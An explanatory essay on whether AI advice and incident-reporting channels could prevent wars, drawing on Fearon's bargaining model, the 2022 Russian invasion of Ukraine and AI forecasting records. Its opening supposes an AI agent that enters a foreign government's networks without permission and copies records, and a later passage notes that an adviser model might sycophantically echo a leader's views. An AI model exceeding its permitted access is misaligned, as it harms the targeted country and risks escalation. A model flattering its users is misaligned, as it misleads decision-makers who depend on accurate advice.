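This might not trigger an alert. Bessent has spoken of "serious incidents", and Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify. If seriousness depended on the damage, officials might decide that a minor breach did not count. However, a Chinese security team that found an intruder coming from an American company's computers might well suspect American intelligence. A better test for preventing miscalculation would be whether the incident could look like a deliberate attack.

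The United States and the Soviet Union made a much more precise agreement in 1971. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless. A similar agreement on AI might require each country to alert the other whenever one of its systems entered the other's government networks without permission, or one of its AI-controlled weapons fired without an order.

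The channel would also depend on each country requiring its AI companies to report incidents quickly. Armies owned the nuclear weapons, so a government would usually hear about a nuclear accident from its own officers. OpenAI is a private company, and Washington cannot warn Beijing about a breach that the company has not discovered or reported. Once a company did report one, someone in government would have to decide whether to pass the report on, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel.

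That official would have reasons to wait. Sending an alert would mean admitting an embarrassing failure and might reveal what an American model could do to Chinese networks. The Soviet government faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 and said nothing publicly until Swedish monitoring stations had detected the radiation. The temptation to stay silent would be greater with a network intrusion, because no one else might notice it.

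If an alert did arrive, Chinese officials could fix the flaw in the portal, find out which records the agent had copied, and block its connections. They could not shut the agent down themselves, because it would be running on computers in another country, so they would have to ask Washington to ask OpenAI to do it. The two governments have not said whether the government receiving an alert could demand a shutdown, or even whether it would be entitled to a reply.

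The alert would be useful mainly for explaining that nobody had ordered the intrusion. If it came within hours, it might prevent a retaliatory cyberattack. After three months, the Chinese government would probably have either missed the breach or already decided who was responsible.

Even a quick explanation might not convince anyone, because an intelligence service caught spying could also blame a runaway agent. When the United States used the hotline in 1967 to explain its fleet movements, the Soviet Union could check the explanation by watching the ships. To check a claim about an AI agent, Chinese investigators would want OpenAI's records of the agent's instructions and actions. Those records could also show them how the company builds and monitors its models, which the United States would not want to share.

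## How could AI advice prevent a war that starts from misjudgment?

Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this claim in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. SPYSCAPE's *Will AI Bring Doom, or Boom?* quotes its premise that every war involves "terrible decisions made under intense pressure and with sharply limited information". Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that Andreessen expects every government leader and military commander to work with an AI partner.

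Andreessen was mainly predicting fewer deaths once a war has begun, and giving generals better advice wouldn't necessarily stop leaders from starting a war they shouldn't. But if poor information leads commanders into bad battles, it probably leads presidents into bad wars too. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* applies the argument to the decision to go to war. The organisation, which gives career advice, writes that humanity has "rushed into countless wars that all parties later regretted". It wants people to build tools that help leaders see what is true and what is likely to happen, and tools that help rivals find and keep agreements. It thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or poor coordination, and few from malice.

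### What an AI adviser could add

Suppose a president is considering invading a neighbouring country. A handful of politicians and senior officers will make the decision, and the officers will rely heavily on intuition. People develop good intuition for a task by practising it many times and seeing the results, as radiologists do with X-rays, but almost nobody has started enough wars to develop it this way.

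An AI adviser could take in far more evidence than this small group could, including the neighbour's newspapers and opinion polls, reports on the condition of both armies, and histories of similar invasions. But it could not read what the neighbour keeps secret. Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy expert interviewed in Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, doubts that AI will solve the problem of gathering intelligence on closed societies such as Russia and North Korea.

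An AI adviser could also state probabilities. If a general says a plan has a good chance of working, the president may hear 90 per cent when the general means 60. Stating probabilities also helps with plans that have several steps, because people often overestimate the chance that every step will succeed. Suppose an invasion succeeds only if the capital falls quickly, the population does not resist, and foreign governments stay out. If each has an 80 per cent chance and they are independent, the invasion has only a 51 per cent chance of succeeding.

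A subordinate who tells the president that a war plan is bad may lose their job. The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed some of the false optimism that precedes wars to leaders surrounding themselves with yes-men. An AI system has no career to protect, so it could give the same warning, though the president could replace it with a more agreeable model.

Simulation would let the president see many ways the war might go. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes giving a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then running it through crises hundreds of times under different conditions. One scenario was a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. Decisive victories were rare, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause, or bargaining after severe damage. Nuclear weapons tended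 to appear when a side was about to lose the campaign, well before its state was in danger of collapse.

Keay wants to explore possible paths to escalation and does not claim to predict which one a crisis will take. The essay argues that the worst strategic disasters come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will unfold. A president who expects a quick victory might reconsider after seeing it in only a few of several hundred runs. But all the runs share one model's assumptions, so they are much weaker evidence than several hundred independent opinions. Keay reached similar conclusions through exercises with human players. This is reassuring, but less so because the model's source texts included wargame material.

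An AI adviser could also imitate the enemy. The Belfer Center at Harvard describes avatars of foreign officials, built from their speeches and writings, with which diplomats could practise before a negotiation. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security says in the Michigan Public story that he foresees simulations of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. In a related project, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of what each side in the Ukraine war wants, to search for terms both might accept.

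*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, reports a test in which an AI model played Russia in an Arctic crisis against defence attachés from NATO countries. The model put realistic pressure on them through economic coercion and deniable operations. However, it tended to make Russia too rational and could underrepresent its leaders' psychology and the regime's own interests. That is a serious flaw in a tool for preventing miscalculation, because a government that relied on such a model might conclude that its neighbour would never do anything as self-damaging as invading.

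### Why there should usually be a deal

These methods could all improve a leader's estimates. Whether better estimates would prevent wars depends on why governments fight, and the political scientist James Fearon gives the standard account in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He starts from the puzzle of why governments go to war when it destroys lives and money, and both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever the war would have decided.

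Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, such as a province they could divide. War would do 15 worth of damage to each, and the winner would take everything. Let *p* be the attacker's chance of winning.

1. The attacker can expect 100*p* − 15 from war, so it will refuse any settlement that gives it less.
2. The defender can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 15 from war. It would therefore rather concede anything up to 100*p* + 15 than fight.
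3. If both accept the same *p*, the most the defender will concede is always 30 more than the least the attacker will take. These 30 points are the bargaining range, and they equal the combined costs of the war.

If both sides put the attacker's chance of winning at 0.5, war is worth 35 to each. Any settlement that gives the attacker between 35 and 65 is better for both than fighting.

Now suppose the attacker thinks its chance of winning is 0.9, while the defender thinks the attacker's chance is 0.4. War looks worth 75 to the attacker, but the defender will concede at most 55, so they can't reach a deal, even though at least one of them must be wrong. With these costs, no deal is possible once the attacker's estimate of its own chances exceeds the defender's estimate of them by more than 30 percentage points.

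An adviser could make a deal possible without changing the attacker's mind about winning. If it showed the attacker that victory would cost 40 instead of 15, an attacker still 90 per cent sure of winning would value war at 50, and both sides could accept a deal between 50 and 55. Correcting the expected cost may be more useful than correcting the odds when leaders expect a quick and easy victory. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* notes that this expectation often precedes wars.

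Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that a true probability of victory exists, even if nobody knows it. The second is that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their countries, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The third is that the states can divide what they are fighting over. This looks doubtful for a throne or a holy city, but governments can often add money or concessions on other matters to a deal. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Nationalism has since made territory much harder to trade.

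Even when a deal exists, the two sides may not find it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war, but that whether a particular war breaks out is closer to a coin toss. If so, good advice could make war less likely across many crises, but nobody could say with confidence that it had prevented a particular war.

### What happens when only one side learns the truth?

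Better information usually benefits whoever receives it, as Andreessen's argument assumes. But in Fearon's model the chance of peace depends on both sides' estimates, and correcting only one of them can raise or lower that chance. The table keeps the prize at 100 and the costs at 15.

| Attacker's estimate of its chances | Defender's estimate of the attacker's chances | Least the attacker will accept | Most the defender will concede | Possible deals |
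|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 75 | 55 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 35 | 55 | 35 to 55 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 15 | 55 | 15 to 55 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 65 | 55 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 65 | 95 | 65 to 95 |

The first two rows show the case enthusiasts have in mind. An overconfident attacker learns that its true chance of winning is 0.5, and a deal becomes possible even though the defender has learned nothing.

In the next two cases, by contrast, correcting a false belief makes war likely. An attacker that wrongly rates its chance of winning at 0.3 thinks war is worth only 15. If the present border gives it 40, it has no reason to fight. Then it learns from an accurate AI system that its true chance is 0.8. It now values war at 65, but the defender still puts the attacker's chance at 0.4 and will not offer more than 55.

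If the defender also learns the truth, a deal is possible again, but the attacker will now demand at least 65 instead of accepting 40. Accurate information shared by both sides can keep the peace by persuading the weaker side to give way, though the people who live in the province may feel little better off.

AI advice could also help each government judge how much winning is worth to it. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which each side decides how far to escalate before conceding, while the risk of a disaster that neither side controls keeps growing. Suppose each government believes that winning is worth 50, but the true value to each is independently equally likely to be 20 or 80. If both learn their true values, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one finds that winning is worth only 20 and concedes sooner. A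 government that finds it is worth 80 will hold out longer. Sorokin and Winter prove that, under fairly general conditions, the earlier concessions outweigh the extra persistence, so peace becomes more likely.

This result depends on the two sides starting out alike. In that case, a small improvement in one side's knowledge also helps, by half as much as improving both. If the two sides start out different, even a small improvement for one can make disaster more likely. Most real rivals differ, so a country cannot assume that getting a better adviser for itself makes everyone safer. 80,000 Hours also worries about unequal access, because a group with better forecasting or negotiating tools could use them to gain an unfair advantage. It recommends making the tools widely available.

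### Wars without a misjudgment

Some wars would happen even if both governments had perfect estimates. Fearon's main example is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

Suppose two states dispute a province. One would win a war today with a probability of 0.7, but its rival is arming so quickly that the chance will fall to 0.2 next year. War is worth 55 to the declining state now and will be worth 5 next year. Both states would prefer to war a permanent settlement worth 60 to the declining state, and the rival would gladly promise one. But both know that next year the rival will have no reason to give more than 5. The rival could hand over the whole province for the coming year, but if a year's control is worth only 10, the declining state would get about 15 in all, so it does better to attack now.

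German leaders in 1914 had this kind of fear about Russia's growing army. An AI adviser that confirmed Russia was growing stronger would not have calmed them. It might have alarmed them further if it had projected that growth more precisely than the German general staff could.

A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. If each side would have a 0.7 probability of winning by attacking first, each would need a settlement worth at least 55 to hold back, but they have only 100 to divide, so no settlement can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. He thinks they usually narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

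Commitment problems can also explain why states fail to divide things that look divisible. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Powell (2006) argues that even disputes over supposedly indivisible prizes are commitment problems.

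*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the temptation to attack a rival that is pulling ahead in AI is also largely a commitment problem. A state close to building superintelligence could not convince its rivals that it would keep its promises afterwards. A trailing government could learn from good advice exactly how little time it had left. Arms control has more to offer here than advice. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. A verified limit on AI could reduce that strength without a war, though the methods for verifying such limits are still incomplete.

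Some of the tools 80,000 Hours recommends would check whether states were keeping their agreements. These would help when a state fears secret cheating, but much less when it fears what a stronger rival will demand openly. Fearon thinks Austria-Hungary would have found it hard to monitor a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans. But even with perfect monitoring, Austria-Hungary could have done little about a breach once Russia was strong enough.

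Fearon's calculation also treats each state as a single decision-maker that bears the costs of its wars, but a leader may bear little of the cost and gain a lot from the fighting. When both sides accept 0.5, the defender will concede up to 65. A leader who escapes all the costs needs a settlement worth 50 instead of 35, so a deal is still possible. If the war also silences the leader's opponents at home, and the leader values that at 20, the leader needs 70 and no deal is possible. A commenter on *AI prediction services and risks of war*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a dictator who could use even a lost war to consolidate power. An AI system might reveal this to everyone without changing the dictator's decision.

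80,000 Hours may be right that malice is rare, but a leader can prefer a war that is good for the leader and bad for the country without being malicious. Fearon considers such motives very important in practice and leaves them out of his analysis only to see how far rational disagreement alone can explain war.

### Bringing both sides to the same estimate

AI advice can help most when two governments disagree about a war's likely result and neither has another strong reason to fight. To prevent the war, the advice must give both governments accurate estimates that are close enough to each other to allow a deal. Its chance of doing so depends on why they disagreed.

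Fearon gives three possible reasons why governments disagree about how a war would go. Emotion may bias leaders' estimates, for example if they believe nationalist talk about their soldiers' courage. War is also so complicated that analysts with the same evidence may reach different conclusions. Or one government may know things that the other does not. An AI adviser is probably most useful against complexity, since AI systems are good at weighing a lot of complicated evidence. Fearon suggests that complexity may cause more of these disagreements than military secrets do. If military secrets often mattered, a leader whose enemy refused to back down should sometimes conclude that the enemy was stronger than expected. Fearon did not know of a clear case of this in any international crisis.

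Secrets did matter in the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack, but Japan did attack and won the war.

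An AI adviser in St Petersburg might not have helped. Most European observers also expected Russia to beat Japan, so a system that read everything published on the subject would probably have repeated the error with more confidence. The British, who were Japan's allies, judged the matter more accurately, but Russia would have needed their private assessments to correct its own.

If Japan had told the Russians how strong it was, they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. A state can get a better deal by looking stronger or more determined than it is, which Fearon calls an incentive to misrepresent, so its rivals discount what it says. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign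 secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A forecast handed to an enemy has the same weakness. If the defender's AI system gives the attacker a 40% chance of success, the attacker will suspect that the defender chose the system, the data or the number to suit itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the general point that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not solve them by default.

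Evidence that a rival cannot easily fake should work better. *AI prediction services and risks of war* cites research by Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, who found that countries with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to get into disputes with heavy casualties. This is encouraging, although countries that can afford such satellites differ from others in many ways. The post gives a reason to doubt that better prediction would have the same effect, which is that governments would look for new ways to be unpredictable. It also warns that governments could disagree about which systems to trust and run separate national ones.

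The two governments could use an AI system that both had tested and could trust. Each would enter its secrets, and the system would report only the odds of victory or a range of possible settlements. 80,000 Hours recommends related tools for limited information sharing, which would let states detect particular threats without exposing everything else.

In 1904 such a system would have needed Japan's real plan, and Japan would have had reason to enter a more impressive one. If Japan had entered its real plan and the system had given Russia far worse odds than the Russians expected, they would have known that Japan had some hidden advantage, and they could have sent reinforcements while they negotiated.

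## Would AI advice have stopped the 2022 invasion of Ukraine?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 with a plan to win in about ten days, and it was still fighting in 2026. Few recent wars are better examples of disastrous misjudgment. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a RUSI study that draws on captured orders, gives one of the most detailed accounts of the Russian plan. Two of its four authors took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions, and they call the study testimony rather than scholarship. Vladimir Putin's private briefings remain secret, so any account of what he believed is partly inferred from what his planners did.

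### What the Kremlin believed

Russian planners meant to occupy Ukraine and annex it by August 2022. Ukrainian forces captured one Russian tank army's timetable, in which its troops expected to be clearing up "individual scattered units" by the tenth day. In autumn 2021, the troops on the border had orders to expect nine months away from their barracks, most of which they would have spent as occupiers.

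The planners expected little resistance from the population. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) reports that the FSB, Russia's main security service, enlarged its Ukraine section in July 2021 from about two dozen people to more than 200. The FSB also paid for opinion surveys in Ukraine. In the February 2022 results, according to RUSI's *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, 27 per cent of Ukrainians trusted the president's office, 11 per cent trusted parliament, and 40 per cent said they would not defend the country. Planners assumed that they could control an apathetic majority through heating, electricity and money. They estimated that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 extra troops.

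They were just as confident in their own army, which had been modernising for more than a decade. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told British officers that Russia had reached parity with the United States in conventional forces. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think his assurances did much to convince the security services that their plan would work.

The Kremlin also expected other countries to do little. When Russia massed troops in spring 2021, Western governments dismissed the threat because the support units needed for an invasion were missing. The Kremlin concluded that it could bring those units up faster than the West could react. A post on the Kennan Institute's blog traces this confidence to Kosovo in 1999 and then Georgia, Crimea and Syria, where Russia sent in troops and the West accepted the result.

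Russia's spies seem to have encouraged the optimism. They told their superiors that their agents in Ukraine would actively help an invasion, and RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) describes a habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses. The head of the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, did ask Putin to delay the invasion, and Putin refused, according to Starr FM's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts* (2023). But the SVR chief wanted more time to prepare, which is different from thinking the invasion was a mistake.

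Very few people knew of the invasion plan, so very few could have objected to it. Even deputy heads of branches in the General Staff learned of it only days beforehand, and combat units got their orders hours before crossing the border. No independent team seems to have red-teamed the plan. It had no fallback and no point at which commanders would decide whether to change course. Zabrodskyi and colleagues consider this more damaging than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society. They found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong.

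### The case that an adviser would have helped

An AI adviser could have raised that question, and much of the evidence it needed was public. RUSI's *Resilient Ukraine* cites a December 2021 poll by a Ukrainian agency in which 50.2 per cent of Ukrainians said they would resist an invasion, including 33.3 per cent of all respondents who said they would take up arms. Ukraine had roughly 30 million adults, so a third would be about ten million people. If only one in twenty of those had meant it, Ukraine would have had 500,000 volunteers, more than twelve times the number of extra troops in the Russian plan.

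The FSB's own surveys also contained warnings. They found that 40 per cent of respondents would not defend Ukraine, which meant that up to 60 per cent might. The surveys also found that 68 per cent trusted the army and 51 per cent thought it could repel an invasion. Those unwilling to defend the country lived disproportionately in the south and east, while Kyiv, the main target, had strong volunteer groups that people trusted.

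Ukraine's army was also stronger than its budget suggested. It had been fighting in the eastern Donbas region since 2014 and had created five new artillery brigades. Poor pay drove many soldiers out after short contracts, which weakened the regular units but left the country with many trained veterans. Russia had about twice as many guns (2,433 to 1,176) and rocket launchers (3,547 to 1,680), but that advantage was hardly enough to guarantee victory in ten days. Massed fire from two Ukrainian artillery brigades blunted the attack on Kyiv.

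The small size of the invasion force was another warning. A common rule of thumb among Western armies is that an occupier facing resistance needs about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For 40 million people that means 800,000. Russia had gathered fewer than 200,000, so its plan made sense only if most Ukrainians gave in.

Russia's recent victories were poor evidence that its forces would succeed in Ukraine in 2022. *Armies and Autocrats*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, argues that the campaigns in Georgia, Crimea and Syria showed nothing about how Russia would do against a determined, well-armed opponent. In Crimea in 2014, 11 Russian attack helicopters and eight transport aircraft full of special forces flew into Ukrainian airspace and survived because Ukraine's commanders refused to give the order to fire. Watling and colleagues think the planners of 2022 hoped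 to repeat that operation, including landings at airfields near Kyiv. The planners had neglected the fuel, ammunition and protection for long convoys that Russian forces would need if Ukraine fought back.

An AI adviser would not have needed any Ukrainian secrets to find these weaknesses. It could have checked each line of the plan for what would happen if Ukraine's president stayed in Kyiv, if the air defences fired, or if the convoys ran out of fuel. Putin's circle had a security reason for not consulting more officers, since any of them might talk. Unlike a human red team, software on a closed computer could have criticised the plan without another person learning of it.

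### Five steps from data to decision

For AI advice to have stopped the invasion, five things had to happen:

1. The necessary data existed, and the system had them.
2. The system made the right forecast from them.
3. The forecast reached Putin.
4. Putin believed it.
5. Believing it, he decided not to invade.

If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole chain would have had a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it would have had a 3 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative. Much of the problem lies outside the software, because a perfect AI system with perfect data would make the first two steps certain but would not change the odds of the other three.

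| | Each uncertain step at 80% | Each uncertain step at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps uncertain | 33% | 3% |
| Data and forecast perfect, three steps uncertain | 51% | 13% |

The record partly supports the first step. Information about Ukraine was plentiful, but information about Russia's own army was less reliable than it looked. Zabrodskyi and colleagues find that the Russian military rewards dishonest reporting. An AI adviser that relied on official readiness reports might have reached the same conclusion as Gerasimov.

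Some of the most important data did not exist before the invasion. RUSI points out that a survey records opinion at one moment, and that air attacks and military casualties often make a population more determined to resist. Two months into the war, over 70 per cent of Ukrainians told a different polling agency that they were prepared to take up arms, about twice the share who had said in December that they would resist with weapons. The system would have had to predict that change from other wars.

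### Would the forecast have been right?

Many Western analysts made the same mistake as the Kremlin. The Intercept (2022) reported in October that American intelligence had predicted Kyiv would fall within a week or two at most, and that the CIA was already planning to support an insurgency after a Russian victory. In *Why didn't Ukraine fall?*, Watling recalls that a week before the invasion, both Washington and the Russian presidential administration expected Kyiv to fall in 72 hours.

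Computers would not necessarily have done better. General David Berger, the head of the US Marine Corps, said in March 2022 that computer models and virtual wargames would have forecast Ukraine's rout within three to four days. *Why the Ukraine War Caught Europe by Surprise* (Datawar, 2022) quotes his remark to show how analysts go wrong when they count troops, weapons and budgets but leave out morale. Russia was spending about ten times as much on its armed forces as Ukraine was.

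RUSI's researchers had read the FSB's surveys, but even they trusted the military balance more. In the first days of the war, they wrote that Russia was capable of defeating Ukraine's forces, and they found it worrying that the Ukrainian public disagreed with professional assessments, though the public turned out to be closer to the truth.

Advice from a language model trained on what experts had written by February 2022 might therefore have agreed with Putin. Its training data would have included some dissent. RUSI's *The Plot to Destroy Ukraine*, published nine days before the invasion, said that Ukrainians would fight, and Watling expected the Russians to get stuck in a gruelling battle for the cities. French military intelligence was roughly right about how the war would go. It thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost, but concluded that Putin therefore had better options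 and would probably not try. The Americans correctly predicted the attack but misjudged how it would go.

It is also unclear what the right forecast was. The invasion failed to take Kyiv, but Zabrodskyi and colleagues judge that the plan could have succeeded if the army had carried it out competently, and that it came much closer to success than most people realise. Russian deception drew Ukrainian forces away from the capital and gave the attackers a 12 to 1 advantage in troops north of it. In southern Ukraine, speed let Russia take control of territory without popular support.

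A perfectly calibrated adviser might have given Putin, say, a 40 per cent chance of a quick victory, and some leaders would invade at those odds. The adviser would have been more useful in describing the more likely outcome, a war lasting years, with enormous casualties and Western weapons arriving throughout. In terms of the bargaining model, this advice would have corrected Putin's estimate of the losses from fighting more than his estimate of the odds of winning.

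### Rhombus Power's forecast

Enthusiasts for AI advice can point to Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor that says its AI predicted the war. According to Fortune (2024), the company used generative AI to predict the full-scale invasion with 80 per cent certainty four months in advance, for a customer in the US government. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who commanded American forces in Afghanistan and now advises Rhombus, wrote in Foreign Policy that the company had predicted the invasion better than the American national security establishment.

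Rhombus's chief executive, Anshu Roy, explained the method in The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023). The company's system detected unusual activity at certain important locations, then identified key people there and examined their purchases, along with business transactions near Russian bases. Roy said the pattern was that of people "preparing for the long haul". This is plausible, because Russian soldiers near the border were getting their nine-month orders around that time, and people who expect to be away that long probably shop differently.

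Predicting the attack would also have been an achievement, since many specialists did not expect it. Reuters spoke to more than a dozen sources, including Western intelligence officials, and nearly all thought an invasion was probably not imminent.

However, this is the company's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot assess it without the original dated forecast and the other forecasts the company made at the time. The New Republic reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That 78 per cent accuracy could be excellent or useless, depending on what was predicted. For example, a program that predicted every morning that North Korea would not launch a missile that day would be right most of the time.

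US intelligence was reaching the same conclusion around late October 2021, four months before the invasion, and the director of national intelligence briefed NATO in November. If Rhombus was ahead, it was probably by weeks.

Even if true, the claim has little bearing on whether AI advice could have prevented the war. Rhombus says it predicted that Russia would attack, but Putin needed a forecast that the attack would go badly, and neither the company nor McChrystal is reported to have made one. An early warning can help the victim and its friends prepare. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) notes that reports of commercial systems predicting the run-up to the invasion have increased interest in using AI for that purpose.

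### The American warnings

The United States in effect tested the later steps of the chain when it forecast the attack accurately and told almost everyone. In March, The Intercept (2022) reported how Washington had probably learned of the plan. Several former intelligence officials doubted that the United States could listen to Putin himself and thought it more likely that it had intercepted the communications of other Russian officials and officers, a growing number of whom had to be told as the orders went out. The troops on the border were also easy to see.

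About three months before the invasion, the CIA's director, William Burns, and the American ambassador in Moscow, John Sullivan, met Nikolai Patrushev, one of Putin's closest advisers. They told him they knew about the plan and the West would respond with severe consequences. Patrushev said nothing about an invasion, but Burns took his manner to mean that Russia's army could achieve whatever it wanted (Massicot 2023). Washington then went public. The Washington Post had published details of the Russian plan by early December, and on 18 February Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack.

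The American warnings did not stop the invasion, but they are an imperfect test of whether good advice would have. The Americans told Moscow that they knew of its plans and that Russia would be punished for invading. They did not say that Russia would lose, and they did not expect it to. Russia also had good reason to discount a threat from a rival. A forecast of failure from a Russian AI system, using Russian data, would have given Moscow different information from a more credible source.

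The response to the American warnings is more discouraging, because it shows that leaders may not believe even an accurate forecast. France, Germany and Ukraine were America's friends and had much to lose from a surprise. Yet officials in Paris and Berlin dismissed the warnings as hysteria and recalled the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Ukraine's defence minister said three days before the invasion that an attack was not imminent. These reactions are evidence against McChrystal's claim to The National that leaders "can't dodge" a threat once the indicators are clear.

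Bad news could reach Putin, since the SVR's request for a delay did, but getting him to accept it was harder. On 21 February 2022 he made his senior officials endorse his Donbas policy one after another on television, where no one would raise doubts. In *The autocrat's intelligence paradox*, Dylan, Gioe and Grossfeld see this as part of a wider pattern in which autocrats rely heavily on their intelligence services but struggle to use them to make better foreign policy.

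In August 2026 another CIA director, John Ratcliffe, visited Moscow and urged Russia to make a deal soon because its military and economic position was deteriorating. Putin had cleared time to meet him but dropped the plan after hearing Ratcliffe's message, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director but decided against it* (2026). The story depends on one anonymous source close to the Kremlin, and Putin may simply have distrusted Ratcliffe.

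The people who chose an AI adviser, fed it data and took its forecasts to Putin would still fear for their jobs. They could leave out an unwelcome forecast or pick a system that gave one he would like. Even if nobody interfered, the system might lean towards Putin's known opinions, a tendency called sycophancy.

Good AI advice might have done more for peace in Western capitals than in Moscow. The Centre for Defence Research (2022), part of Australia's defence department, says the expectation of a quick Russian victory was a key reason many Western states hesitated to give Kyiv advanced weapons. If an AI system had convinced them in mid-2021 that Ukraine could hold out, they might have sent the weapons earlier, and Putin would have faced a visibly stronger opponent. But he might have attacked sooner, before the weapons arrived.

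### Was it a misjudgment at all?

The last step of the chain depends on why Putin invaded. Tuncdogan (2025), in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk*, argues that analysts paid too little attention to how secure Putin was at home. Most leaders, including dictators, need the support of a group of insiders, who tend to dislike big risks. After more than two decades in power, Putin had replaced these insiders or brought them under his control. A failed war would do Russia great harm but might do him little, at least for a while. Tuncdogan adds that Putin had long believed Ukraine was an integral part of Russia.

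If that is the whole explanation, an AI adviser would have made no difference. A leader who thinks he is correcting a historical injustice, and who expects to survive a failure, may go ahead even after hearing that the odds are poor. Datawar makes a related point about sanctions, arguing that Western governments assumed Moscow would weigh costs and benefits as they did, when a confrontation might even have increased the Russian government's support at home.

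Tuncdogan accepts that Putin misjudged both Russia's army and Ukraine's resilience, but does not think this is the whole explanation. He argues that Putin's entrenchment made the misjudgment worse, because subordinates who depended on him flattered him and filtered out bad news. On this account, Putin was secure enough in power to take the risk of invading, which he underestimated because he was too optimistic.

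The plan suggests that the optimism was real and mattered. Russian units drove towards Kyiv in road columns, with orders to bypass any resistance. Planners spared power stations and railways because they expected to be running them within weeks. A leader who foresaw a long war and chose it anyway would surely have called up reserves and stockpiled supplies first.

The timing of the invasion also supports this. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that Russia tried to seize Ukraine in 2014 and pulled back, and that the SVR and other parts of the government urged a more deliberate attack in 2015. If Putin's view of Ukraine was as old as Tuncdogan says, it cannot by itself explain why he waited until 2022. His beliefs about how difficult an invasion would be may explain the delay. By 2022 he had a modernised army, surveys describing Ukrainians as apathetic, and evidence from the previous spring that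 the West would react too slowly.

However, when Putin learned within weeks that his assumptions were wrong, he moved his forces to the Donbas and kept fighting for years. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that accurate information would not have deterred him, because abandoning a war is harder than not starting one. By April 2022, Russia had already suffered heavy casualties and sanctions, and retreat would have meant admitting failure. In January, he could have sent the troops home and called the buildup an exercise, as he had the previous spring.

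The last step could also fail if Putin believed the forecast and responded by improving the plan. Russia could have at least partly fixed almost every weakness an adviser might have found, by concentrating on fewer lines of attack, briefing the troops properly, bringing more fuel or mobilising reserves first. The SVR's chief had asked for time to prepare. With a good adviser, Putin might have granted it and invaded later with a better chance of winning.

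## How well can AI systems forecast wars?

AI advice can prevent a misjudged war only if the forecast behind it is right. Until 2025 the best human forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems, but they are now about equally accurate on ordinary questions about politics, business and sport. Wars are harder to forecast because they are rare, and the leaders who start them hide their plans and can change their minds.

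### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an invasion an 80 per cent chance scores:

- (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens
- (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not

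The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. However, a single forecast is weak evidence of skill. Rhombus Power's claimed 80 per cent forecast of the invasion of Ukraine would score 0.04, but so would the same forecast from someone who says 80 per cent about everything.

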